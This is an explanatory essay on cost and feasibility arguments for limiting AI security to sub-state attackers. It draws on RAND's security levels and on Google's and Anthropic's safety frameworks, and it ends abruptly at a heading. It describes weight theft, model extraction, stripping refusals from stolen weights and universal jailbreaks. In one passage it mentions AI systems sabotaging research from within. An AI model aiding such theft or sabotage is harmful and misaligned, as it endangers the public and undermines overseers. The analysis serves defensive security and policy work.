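# Cost and feasibility arguments for limiting AI safeguards to sub-state attackers

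## Attackers, security levels and the three parts of the argument

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, try to stop outsiders from stealing them and users from getting dangerous help from them, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network. For both threats, they have to decide which attackers to plan for. Developers design their strongest safeguards against sub-state attackers, meaning anyone without a capable state's resources behind them, from a lone user to an organised crime group. They mostly leave the best-resourced states out of scope. Three of their reasons concern cost and feasibility: protection against states would cost too much, it would slow research, and it would achieve little, or prove impossible, unless every developer adopted it.

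### Model weights and what theft undoes

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and they then hold what the model can do. They matter so much because they are the product of everything expensive about building a model: the computing power, the data and the research. The standard study of how to protect them is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by RAND, an American research organisation. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

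A thief who copies the finished file avoids that cost and needs only two other things. One is the computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The other is the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights themselves.

Theft also removes the deployment safeguards, the measures that stop lawful users of a model from getting dangerous help from it. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but whoever holds the weights can train the refusals out, as Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres. Classifiers are separate programs that screen requests and answers on the developer's servers, so a copy on someone else's machines runs without them. Account checks don't apply because the thief has no account. NTIA,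 the US government's telecommunications agency, noted the same effect in models whose developers publish the weights openly, because people run them on their own hardware, which limits anyone's capacity to monitor misuse.

A developer can patch a classifier or close an account, but it cannot recall a leaked model file. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

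Weight security, meaning measures that prevent theft of a model's weights or tampering with them, does not stop a paying customer from talking the model into explaining something it should not. RAND therefore left the misuse of legitimate access out of its study, and its scale of security levels grades only weight security. Weight security and deployment safeguards overlap in one case, where an attacker sends a model many queries through the ordinary customer interface and uses the answers to reconstruct it or train an imitation. RAND counts both techniques, known as model extraction and model distillation, as routes to theft. Its countermeasures include a cap on queries per set of credentials, which looks much like a deployment safeguard.

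A claim that "safeguards against states cost too much" therefore has to specify the kind of safeguard, because evidence about one kind is of little use in judging another. A classifier adds computing cost to every query and sometimes blocks a harmless one. An isolated network costs money to build and takes up the time of the staff who work inside it.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Nevo and colleagues drew on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior security staff at frontier AI companies. They sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matched each class to a security level, SL1 to SL5. Each budget below is the maximum for a single operation, and each class includes the capabilities of all lower classes.

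| Class | Staff and expertise | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical operations | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks by more experienced ones | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; low-priority attacks by capable groups | SL2 |
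| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; insiders have access but far fewer resources | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and the like | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
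| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states put first | SL5 |

The line between sub-state attackers and states falls between OC3 and OC4. Staff and budget both grow tenfold there, but the bigger change is in starting position, since a crime syndicate cannot buy legal cover or a tap on the telephone network. The classes apply to operations rather than to governments or groups, so a poorly equipped government's hackers may reach only OC3. An employee with a grudge belongs in OC3, while one planted by an intelligence service is part of a state operation.

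RAND's experts also estimated how likely each class is to succeed with each of 38 routes of attack, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. They assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic protection. Amateurs (OC1) have a better than 60 per cent chance on none of the routes. By a count of the published scores, OC2 attackers pass that mark on two routes, OC3 on thirteen, OC4 on eighteen and OC5 on twenty-nine. The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about states. Success means one useful step towards the weights, not the whole theft. Even so, top criminal groups and insiders (OC3) are already formidable, so a developer that plans only for them still has a hard task. Moving from OC4 to OC5 adds eleven routes, compared with five for the move from OC3 to OC4.

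Some attack routes are open almost only to states. Nevo and colleagues count about a dozen in the summary of their report and eight in the body, but their printed scores give nine. These routes include planting a job candidate, picking up the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off, and pressuring the company through an outside party with leverage over it. The claim that states are a different and more expensive problem is based on the need to defend against these routes, which a defence against crime syndicates can ignore.

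The security levels offer less certainty as the attackers become more capable. A system at SL3 can "likely thwart" crime syndicates or insiders, and one at SL4 can likely thwart most standard state operations. A system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. Each level includes all the measures of the one below. RAND's benchmark for SL2 keeps weights on servers and off laptops. At SL3 the company centralises the copies, lets staff reach them only through software that makes copying hard, and adds an insider-threat programme. At SL4 it isolates the storage and adds a hardware egress limit, which caps how much data can leave per unit of time. At SL5 it air-gaps all weights not in production use, which means physically separating them from every outside network. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight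 at SL5.

SL4 and SL5 are separate targets, though discussions of "protection against states" often treat them as one. The leading cyber powers can each mount OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year. They mount OC5 operations a handful at a time, with a hundred times the budget. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible but did not say this of SL4. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, thinks SL5 requires coordination between companies and government but SL4 and below do not. The difficulty of SL5 therefore does not justify stopping at SL3 without a separate reason for declining SL4.

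RAND intended the levels to be used alongside frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers say which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. The levels don't specify how much security a given model needs. They also rest on an assumption about what an attacker can do with a given number of people, amount of time and budget, which AI may change. In a proposal for a national effort to reach SL5, published by the American think tank IFP, members of the RAND team expect AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly powerful. If ten criminals with good AI tools can do what a hundred intelligence officers did in 2024, SL3 no longer protects against criminals, and the case for stopping at SL3 weakens even if states do nothing differently.

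### Three claims about cost, and one about need

Testing whether SL4 and SL5 are too expensive requires an estimate of the extra cost of going from SL3 to SL4, and a separate one for going from SL4 to SL5. The cost of SL3 itself can be left out, because a developer that takes crime syndicates seriously is paying for it anyway. The estimates would have to cover buildings, hardware, guards and security staff, and be compared with the developer's other spending. RAND observes that cost and effort rise significantly from level to level, but that ranks the levels without giving amounts. The budgets in the table above don't provide the amounts either, because they are for attacks rather than defence. A state might spend a billion dollars on one attack, and stopping that attack could cost far less or far more.

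"Too slow for research" concerns innovation cost: the speed, access or product quality that a safeguard takes away. This can be high even when the financial cost is low. Limiting access to the weights to a few dozen people, for example, costs almost nothing but might hobble a research team. A company could also spend a lot on a second ring of guards without researchers noticing. Evidence of innovation cost would be a measured loss, such as fewer experiments per month or more time to finish a training run, found by comparing a company before and after it adopts a measure, or comparable teams with and without it.

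Most of the available evidence is judgement. Thiergart holds that the extreme compartmentalisation usual in secret government programmes, where each person learns only what their own task requires, would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to model weights. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They were similarly divided over egress limits, which some considered very useful and compatible with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and severely harmed that work. RAND thought that better interfaces, which let researchers use the weights without being able to copy them, could ease much of the conflict over access.

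The burden of security also depends on what the company is protecting. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND scale to research ideas, the techniques that make models better. These ideas are spread across conversations, documents and people's memories, so protecting them restricts daily work much more than protecting a central file of weights does. A company could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2. Evidence that secrecy about ideas slows research is therefore weak evidence that securing weights would slow it too.

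The last of the three cost claims, "useless or impossible alone", combines several arguments about other actors. The marginal risk argument is that a safeguard on one model adds little when comparable models elsewhere lack it, because a thief or malicious user will turn to those models instead. The unilateral disadvantage argument is that a developer loses ground to rivals who do not carry the same burden. The third argument, which Thiergart makes about SL5, is that a single company may be unable to build the protection without chip suppliers, cloud providers and a government. The third is an engineering question, while the first two are predictions about behaviour that cost figures cannot test.

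Cost and feasibility arguments need a model of how rivals and thieves respond. The model has to include how far the next-best unprotected system is behind the leader, since a thief who is turned away or a user who is refused loses at least that much. It also has to cover whether attackers switch targets or spend more on the same one, and whether customers and staff move to less careful competitors. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) supplies one component, a framework in which actors weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost of reproducing a capability falls, more actors have a reason to get it. In this framework, a safeguard at one developer may delay them, and its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what anyone does with the time.

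Developers often give a fourth reason alongside these three, which is that the harm in question does not come from states. A developer might argue, for example, that a government able to steal a frontier model already has its own weapons scientists, so the model's help with a pathogen matters far more in the hands of an amateur. This is a claim about the benefit of protection against states, which would be pointless even if it were free if the claim is right, but might be worth a very high price if it is wrong. Testing the claim would require assessing what states would do with the model, including whether the copy would stay with them, because criminals could steal the weights from a state that holds them.

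People who work on the problem treat cost and need as separate questions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and found that those who stressed either the need for strong security or its high cost did not generally dispute the other. They disagreed over whether the benefit justified the cost in a particular organisation. The discussion was about research ideas rather than model weights, and only 20 people took part.

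The marginal risk argument is the easiest to confuse with "not needed", since both conclude that a safeguard would prevent little harm. But if every developer protected its models equally well, the marginal risk argument would no longer apply, because a thief would have no easier target. The "not needed" claim, that states are not the source of the harm, would be unaffected.

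## What developers' published policies say about cost and acting alone

Developers' frontier safety frameworks contain most of their public reasons for leaving states out of scope. Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have revised theirs repeatedly since 2023, so readers can see which reasons appeared early, which were added later and which were removed. Other developers, including OpenAI, have their own frameworks and may have other reasons.

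A company's framework is good evidence of what it will argue in public, but not of what it spends or how secure it is. Google, for instance, writes that its actual security may commonly exceed the levels it recommends, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

Google's and Anthropic's policies hardly mention money. Google is concerned that safeguards could slow innovation, and Anthropic is concerned that one company may be unable to provide some safeguards alone. For models at the lower danger thresholds, though, both companies argue mainly that safeguards against the excluded attackers are not needed, because they expect the harm to come from others.

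### Google's levels and the reasons beside them

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, listed five levels of security for model weights, numbered 0 to 4. At level 4, which Google placed near the top of RAND's scale, staff would generally have no access to the weights, even with a colleague's approval. Hardened software and chips would make attacks difficult even for well-funded adversaries. The framework therefore included something close to protection against the most capable states, but Google planned to decide later which model capabilities would require each level. It called it crucial to balance reducing risk against "fostering access and innovation".

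Nine months later, version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) replaced Google's own scale with RAND's and recommended a level for each "critical capability level", Google's term for a point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.0 (2025) followed that September, and version 3.1 (2026) the next April.

| What the model can do | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Google's reason in version 3.1, in brief | Kind of reason |
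|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it as an OC3 group could | Not needed |
| Help with high-impact cyber attacks | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ | States may want it, but automated defence and social adaptation could limit the harm | Not needed, plus innovation cost |
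| Change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale | Not covered | SL2 | SL2+ | Harm builds up slowly and society can defend itself | Not needed, plus innovation cost |
| Speed up AI research substantially | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 | Theft could have lasting effects, but the weights are only part of what speeds research up | Partly needed, limited by innovation cost |
| Fully automate AI research | SL4, by the whole field | SL4, by the whole field | SL4, by the whole field | Theft could be catastrophic, which justifies substantial innovation costs | Needed, but of little use alone |

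None of the three versions assigns SL5 to any capability. The thresholds changed slightly between versions. Version 2.0 had two cyberattack thresholds, both at SL2, and its weapons threshold covered only people with few resources.

Google does not cite cost in its explanation for weapons. It accepts that a leak could be highly damaging because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build. It still stops below SL3 because the amateurs and small groups who would gain most from the model's help have little skill at stealing models. This assumes that the thief and the eventual user are the same person. A skilled group could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and an amateur could then get the model without stealing it. Google does not address this possibility in its explanation, although its general argument for securing weights is that a leak gives dangerous capabilities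 to whoever obtains them.

Innovation costs matter most in Google's policy on cyber attacks. In version 2.0, Google considered the harm from model theft ambiguous because defenders would also have better tools, and it treated that ambiguity as a reason against security levels "with higher costs to innovation". Since version 3.0, it has conceded that well-resourced states might want such a model, but it still concludes that higher security "and the resulting costs to innovation, are likely not warranted", because automated defence and social adaptation could absorb much of the damage. This conclusion depends on Google's reduced estimate of the benefit of higher security. If defence lagged behind attack for a year or two, that benefit might well justify the same costs to innovation. Google doesn't say how large those costs would be or give evidence about how fast defence would catch up.

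Google has also extended this kind of argument. In version 2.0, it cited the cost to innovation as a reason against more security only for cyber attacks. By version 3.0, it did so for three of its five capabilities, adding manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. For the last of these, it had originally recommended "substantially strengthened security" without qualification. It then added that any speed-up would come from whole systems of models built into researchers' workflows, so a thief with only the weights would gain less. That point is reasonable, but it is a prediction about how AI research will be organised, and a thief with capable engineers could rebuild some of the workflow.

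The exception is a model that can fully automate AI research, for which Google recommends SL4 safeguards "even though they may have substantial innovation costs", because a thief with enough computing power could use the model to reach much more dangerous capabilities in a short time. Google has kept this recommendation since version 2.0. It evidently weighs innovation costs against the harm and thinks the field should accept those costs when the harm is large enough.

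### What SL2+ adds

Google introduced SL2+, which is not on RAND's scale, in version 3.1 for the three misuse capabilities (weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation). It starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's examples include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks for staff with sensitive access, checks of training data for tampering, and round-the-clock teams that look for and respond to intruders. Google also lists exercises that imitate "advanced persistent threat" groups, the security industry's name for patient, well-equipped intruders, many of whom work for states.

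Insiders and leading criminal groups are OC3 attackers, and RAND's matching security level for them is SL3. Google is therefore aiming at much the same attackers but starting from a lower level, SL2+. Google says SL3 may include everything in SL2+, plus measures to stop any one person from accessing the weights alone, harden the infrastructure and prevent data from leaving. Those are central protections against a dishonest employee, and SL2+ as Google describes it need not include them. It is hard to judge from outside how much this matters in practice, because Google follows RAND's goals for each level rather than its lists of concrete measures.

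When Google raised the three levels, it kept the explanations beside them almost word for word, so it now justified stopping at SL2+ with the argument it had used for stopping at SL2. Google did not say that the threat had grown or that the extra measures cost less than it had feared. The change therefore shows little about cost, except that Google found this step acceptable.

### Google's condition about other developers

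Under version 1.0 of its policy, Google would pause development or deployment, or add other protocols such as more precise tests, if a model came close to a dangerous capability before the right safeguards were ready. This commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework began to take other developers into account in version 2.0. It said its recommended security levels would be effective only if the entire frontier AI field applied them, and "of limited social utility if not". It stressed that the field as a whole had to take on SL4, and said the company's own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The accompanying post, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), called security a "collective-action problem", meaning that each party's effort is worth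 much less if the others make none. The post therefore argued for common industry standards, noting that strong security takes time to build.

Google had removed the sentence about its own adoption by version 3.0, in September 2025, and has not restored it. It still writes that its safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This remaining claim is weaker because it concerns what Google's security would achieve, not whether Google would provide it. But the removal makes less practical difference than it appears to, because version 3.0 also let Google accept less than the recommended level of security if its security matched or exceeded that of comparable models.

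Google changed a neighbouring clause in the same revision. Under version 2.0, Google might lower a recommendation if comparable models were already widely available and had not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks. This "not needed" test requires some sign that the capability is less dangerous than people feared. Under version 3.0, it is enough that comparable public models have weaker security, because higher security would then bring little benefit. This marginal risk argument can justify lower security even for a capability that everyone agrees is dangerous.

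The argument that security is of little use if only one developer adopts it applies to other attackers as well as states. If a rival guards a dangerous model badly, a criminal gang can steal the rival's copy as easily as an intelligence service can, and probably more easily than it could steal Google's. Google accepts this, since it attaches the warning to all its recommendations. Yet it recommends SL2+ for weapons without special emphasis on the rest of the field, and adds that emphasis only at SL4, where it also expects substantial costs. The argument at SL4 therefore depends on both the expense of the protection and its limited benefit unless rivals adopt it too. If SL4 turned out to be cheap, the need for rivals to adopt it would matter no more than it does at SL2+.

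The value of acting alone also depends on how far ahead the model is. The first company to automate AI research might hold the only such system for months, during which a thief could not steal one from anyone else. Google's policy allows for this in principle. One of its grounds for relaxing a level is that a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models, and a model that far ahead would not qualify. Google does not reconcile this with its statement that the recommendations work only if the entire field follows them.

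### Anthropic's scope before 2026

Anthropic initially aimed for more protection against states than Google did. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 for the first models that could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023) said that ASL-3 security should make non-state attackers unlikely to succeed and leave states unable to steal the weights "without significant expense". For states, the aim was therefore to make theft expensive, not to prevent it. Anthropic's announcement of the policy (2023) also gave the use of models by "terrorists or state actors" to create bioweapons as an example of deliberate misuse.

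The first policy also bound Anthropic more tightly than later ones. Anthropic committed to pausing the development of more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It said it could envisage loosening these restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) specified which attackers ASL-3 security should stop. The list appears in version 2.2 (2025), and Anthropic's record of changes shows that the only later amendment to it concerned insiders. It covers political hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for instance by compromising an employee, and about ten non-state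 groups with state-level resources or backing.

Anthropic excluded these attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that an ASL-3 model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. At this level Anthropic relies only on the "not needed" argument and not on cost. In principle, anyone with access to the model and some weapons expertise could test that argument.

The same reasoning led Anthropic to plan for state actors as models became stronger. In version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and it expected to require ASL-4 safeguards for them. For models that could dramatically speed up AI progress, it required at least ASL-4 security, which it described as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. It wrote that it believed its required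 safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Under an exception dating from version 2.0, however, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the overall risk.

### The insider exclusion in version 2.2

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the scope of ASL-3 security. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and also "sophisticated" insiders with no link to a state. In its public log of policy versions, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision to a footnote.

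ASL-3 must guard against "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process the weights, but it excludes sophisticated insiders, who have lasting access or can ask for temporary access. The exclusion therefore covers the employees who work with the weights, including one who acts alone out of anger or greed. RAND puts that person in OC3, alongside crime syndicates, so ASL-3 falls short of SL3 against this kind of sub-state attacker.

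Anthropic again justified the change by need. At the weapons threshold, it argued, the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any request) is more likely than theft to cause this. It said the few employees who could steal the weights hardly affect the risk. At the threshold for automated research, it was concerned about AI systems sabotaging the company's work from within, which generally requires no theft.

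The argument about weapons is incomplete because the small number of possible thieves limits the likelihood of a theft but not the damage. One employee who publishes the weights gives everyone an unguarded model at once. Anthropic may have thought the chance too small to matter, but it published no estimate. It switched on its ASL-3 safeguards that same month, so a sceptic might suspect that it cut a requirement it was not ready to meet. The policy documents neither support nor rule out that suspicion, since the only argument in them is about whether the requirement was needed.

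### The 2026 split between company plans and industry recommendations

The argument changed on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of other companies from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.4 (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps that sentence. Between these versions, Anthropic revised the definitions of two capability thresholds but did not change the security it recommends for them.

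The thresholds in the older and newer policies do not line up exactly, but they are close enough to compare.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's requirement in May 2025 | Anthropic's own plan in July 2026 | Its recommendation for the industry in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass harm | ASL-3 safeguards, against misuse and theft by non-state attackers | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous |
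| Help expert teams develop new weapons | ASL-4 safeguards expected, details to follow | ASL-3 protections over a wider range of uses, plus proposals to policymakers | Security at roughly SL4 |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by state-level adversaries | Research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, logs of all critical development work, outside review | Security at roughly SL4, so that even teams backed by top-tier states gain little |

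In the lower two rows, a company requirement became a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic still works on the problem through security research it calls "moonshot" projects, and reported in April 2026 that it had launched them and set more detailed goals. It has promised to complete these projects, but not to keep states out. Anthropic has also made some commitments that apply only if its rivals are far behind or equally careful. Neither Anthropic nor Google now promises to reach SL4 on its own for any capability.

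Anthropic's recommended level may also be too low for its own aim. For automated research, Anthropic wants no user or team to become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights, and it explicitly includes teams backed by top-tier states. A model that could do the work of an entire AI laboratory is a natural target for a top-priority state operation, and defending against one calls for SL5 on RAND's scale.

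Anthropic would set the required security level by the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to guard their weights against one another, so joint action would lower the level each company needs, as well as making each company's security more worthwhile. This argument, which Google does not make, depends on how far the members could trust each other and on whether the states with the best hackers would be inside the regime.

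### Anthropic's argument that it cannot act alone

Anthropic's case for the split has two parts, which require different evidence. One is that acting alone would put a careful developer at a disadvantage. If it paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

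The scenario depends on the developer having to pause research to reach SL4. If it could build the safeguards while research continued, it would still face expense and inconvenience, but rivals would catch up much less. The argument therefore depends on the safeguards taking long enough, or disrupting research enough, to slow the company down. Anthropic gives no estimate of that delay.

The other part concerns feasibility. Anthropic (2026), in the post that explains version 3.0, writes that the stronger safeguards in its earlier policy "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". It illustrates this with RAND's statements that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. This is accurate about SL5, but Anthropic recommends SL4 to the industry, and neither RAND nor Thiergart describes SL4 that way. The evidence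 Anthropic cites therefore does not explain why it cannot commit to SL4.

It is also hard to test whether the earlier safeguards were impossible, because Anthropic never fully specified them. In 2023 it promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define each next level's tests in advance, as an unnecessary complication. Its May 2025 policy still left the details of ASL-4 to a future update, and the February 2026 post calls the higher levels "largely undefined". Anthropic now considers fixed lists of controls too rigid and prefers to state which attackers a developer must show it can withstand. That may be a better approach to policy, but an engineer cannot estimate the cost of meeting a standard that only lists attackers.

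In the same post, Anthropic extends the claim to deployment safeguards. It says that when it wrote the first policy, it already expected that, acting alone, it would find it difficult or impossible to make its models highly robust against misuse by state-level actors. It gives no example, and the need for outside help is less obvious here than for weight security. A company can train its own classifiers and test them against its own models without help from rivals. It might need a government's help to identify customers who secretly work for a foreign state, but Anthropic does not say that it means this.

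Anthropic reports other pressures besides feasibility. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but longer studies had not shown that the risk was high. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would be helping to provide the strongest safeguards by the time it needed them, but they had moved slowly in what it calls an anti-regulatory political climate. It could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but says it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. The split is more candid than that, though it makes progress towards SL4 depend on an agreement that does not exist.

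### Other companies' models as an excuse

Anthropic's view of the marginal risk argument has changed more than Google's. In a footnote to its first policy, Anthropic said it might relax safeguards if society's defences improved or if dangerous information became more widely available. It refused to count other companies' language models as part of that information, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". The fact that other models pose a catastrophic risk, it wrote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

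Anthropic gave up that position in version 2.0, along with the exception for a less careful rival. Under version 3.4, it may go ahead partly on the grounds that other developers' systems make the risk unavoidable anyway, but only under certain conditions. If it judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, it must publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. When the argument plays a major part in a decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Anthropic also commits to saying when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if their share of the total risk is small.

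Google makes the argument less formally, and most openly for deployment safeguards. Since version 3.0 of its policy, Google's decision on whether a model is safe to release may take into account whether another company's public model has the same dangerous capability and weaker safeguards. If so, Google reasons that its own release is less likely to add much risk. It lists this factor for misuse but not for models that accelerate or automate AI research. It makes no specific claim about the cost of deployment safeguards, saying only that all safeguards should be in proportion to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

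Both companies would accept the marginal risk argument as a reason to loosen safeguards against anyone, including amateurs. A freely available model without safeguards is at least as useful to a lone user as to a state, which can often find its own experts. So the argument can explain why a developer does less overall, but not why it guards against criminals but not states.

### The one published figure

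The policies contain few figures on cost. Google mentions "costs to innovation" in every version of its policy from 2.0 on, but it has never said what it would count as a cost, whether fewer experiments, slower product launches or hours lost to access requests, and it has published no monetary figure.

Anthropic has published one figure, an estimate in version 2.2 of its policy that meeting the ASL-3 security standard would take about 5 to 10 per cent of its staff, including those doing "security-adjacent" work. In a company of 2,000 people, that would be 100 to 200. The figure is a forecast, "security-adjacent" is a vague term, and the estimate omits hardware, buildings and the time that security takes from other staff. The ASL-3 standard also excludes targeted attacks by states. A developer would need most of those staff just to keep criminals out, so the figure doesn't show what protection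 against states would add. The estimate does not appear in version 3.4.

Anthropic comes closest to a claim about money in its February 2026 post, where it says it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but warns that this may not hold at higher levels. It does not say at what point the cost would become unreasonable. Both companies say the whole industry should reach SL4 for the most dangerous models, but neither has published a budget, a staffing estimate or a forecast of the research time it would take up.

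## Engineering assessments of what protection against states would require

Security engineers have described what SL4 and SL5 would involve in more detail than Google or Anthropic have. Their lists of measures are detailed enough to show which would cost money, which would take time and which would restrict researchers, but they include hardly any cost estimates.

### How RAND's experts arrived at the levels

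RAND based its five security levels mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government security specialists, six came from the security industry, four had previously worked at frontier AI organisations, and two studied insider threats. RAND asked the experts which measures they would most advocate after weighing the benefits against the costs, including lost productivity. It published the measures but not what the experts thought each would cost.

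RAND included most of the 38 attack routes on its list because it found a real case of each. It included some others because most of the experts who commented thought they were new but likely, and a few because several experts said states had used them in secret. The experts estimated the chances of success in bands of 20 percentage points. RAND showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could debate the scores. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes.

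RAND assigned defences to security levels largely by attackers' estimated chances of success, placing each defence at the lowest level whose matching attackers had more than a 20 per cent chance. Crime syndicates (OC3) have an estimated 60 to 80 per cent chance of getting help from an employee through bribery, so defences against bribery start at SL3. They have at most a 20 per cent chance of planting a job candidate, while leading state groups (OC4) have a 40 to 60 per cent chance, so defences against planted candidates start at SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists in further rounds of consultation and added overlapping layers in case one failed. The 20 per cent threshold is a judgement, and a higher one would have moved some measures and their costs up a level.

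The scores describe attacks on a company with basic security. RAND did not estimate how often the same attackers would succeed against SL3 or SL4, so its study can't show how much theft the extra spending would prevent. Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, so protection against states would cost nothing extra. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, and that money spent on SL5 would therefore be wasted. RAND's levels reflect a position between these views, but the study has no test results that could settle the disagreement.

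Public records of past attacks are an incomplete guide to what protection against states would require. Many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Judging a defence by what an attack would cost is also hard, because a state that already owns the tools pays little to reuse them.

### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 add

RAND's benchmarks list dozens of measures. The ones below bear most directly on cost, and each level also includes everything to its left.

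| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | At least 24 people or 5 per cent of all staff, whichever is more | About 100 or more, at least ten with experience of state-level attackers | A dedicated team looking for unknown software flaws |
| Access to weights | At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights with capped output, 50 may work with them on an isolated network, and 20 may copy them | No phones or laptops near the storage; closer monitoring of people with access | Armed guards; nobody works alone |
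| Data leaving | A cap on output from researchers' own code, for example 1 per cent of the size of the weights a year | A hardware cap on all connections together, for example 5 per cent a year | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, with several people approving each removal |
| Hardware | No machines shared with other organisations | A separate room at least; audits of all device hardware | Mathematical proof that key components work as designed |
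| Software | Two people approve sensitive changes | Only reviewed applications run; a 24-hour wait for changes to the code that controls access to the weights | Written in-house or supplied by an extremely reliable source |

Research methods have to change at SL3, because even authorised staff can no longer read the weights directly. RAND notes that many existing workflows break this rule, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model). Because SL3 already requires this change, it is not part of the extra burden of stopping states.

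At SL4, RAND expects "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency". Popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the software review because they depend on so many other packages, and securing or replacing them would take a very large effort. Ordinary cloud services probably could not provide the required isolation, though a custom service might. The security team would also be able to veto product and network decisions, a burden that would not appear in the security budget.

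Hiring security staff is a smaller obstacle. A company of 2,000 people needs 100 security staff at SL3, which is about the minimum for SL4. SL4 would require more specialised people, but even at $1 million each, 100 would cost $100 million a year. RAND's staffing figures therefore give little support to the claim that SL4 is unaffordable for a large developer. The costs of lost research time and rebuilding software could be much larger, and RAND did not estimate them.

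### The meaning of "currently not possible"

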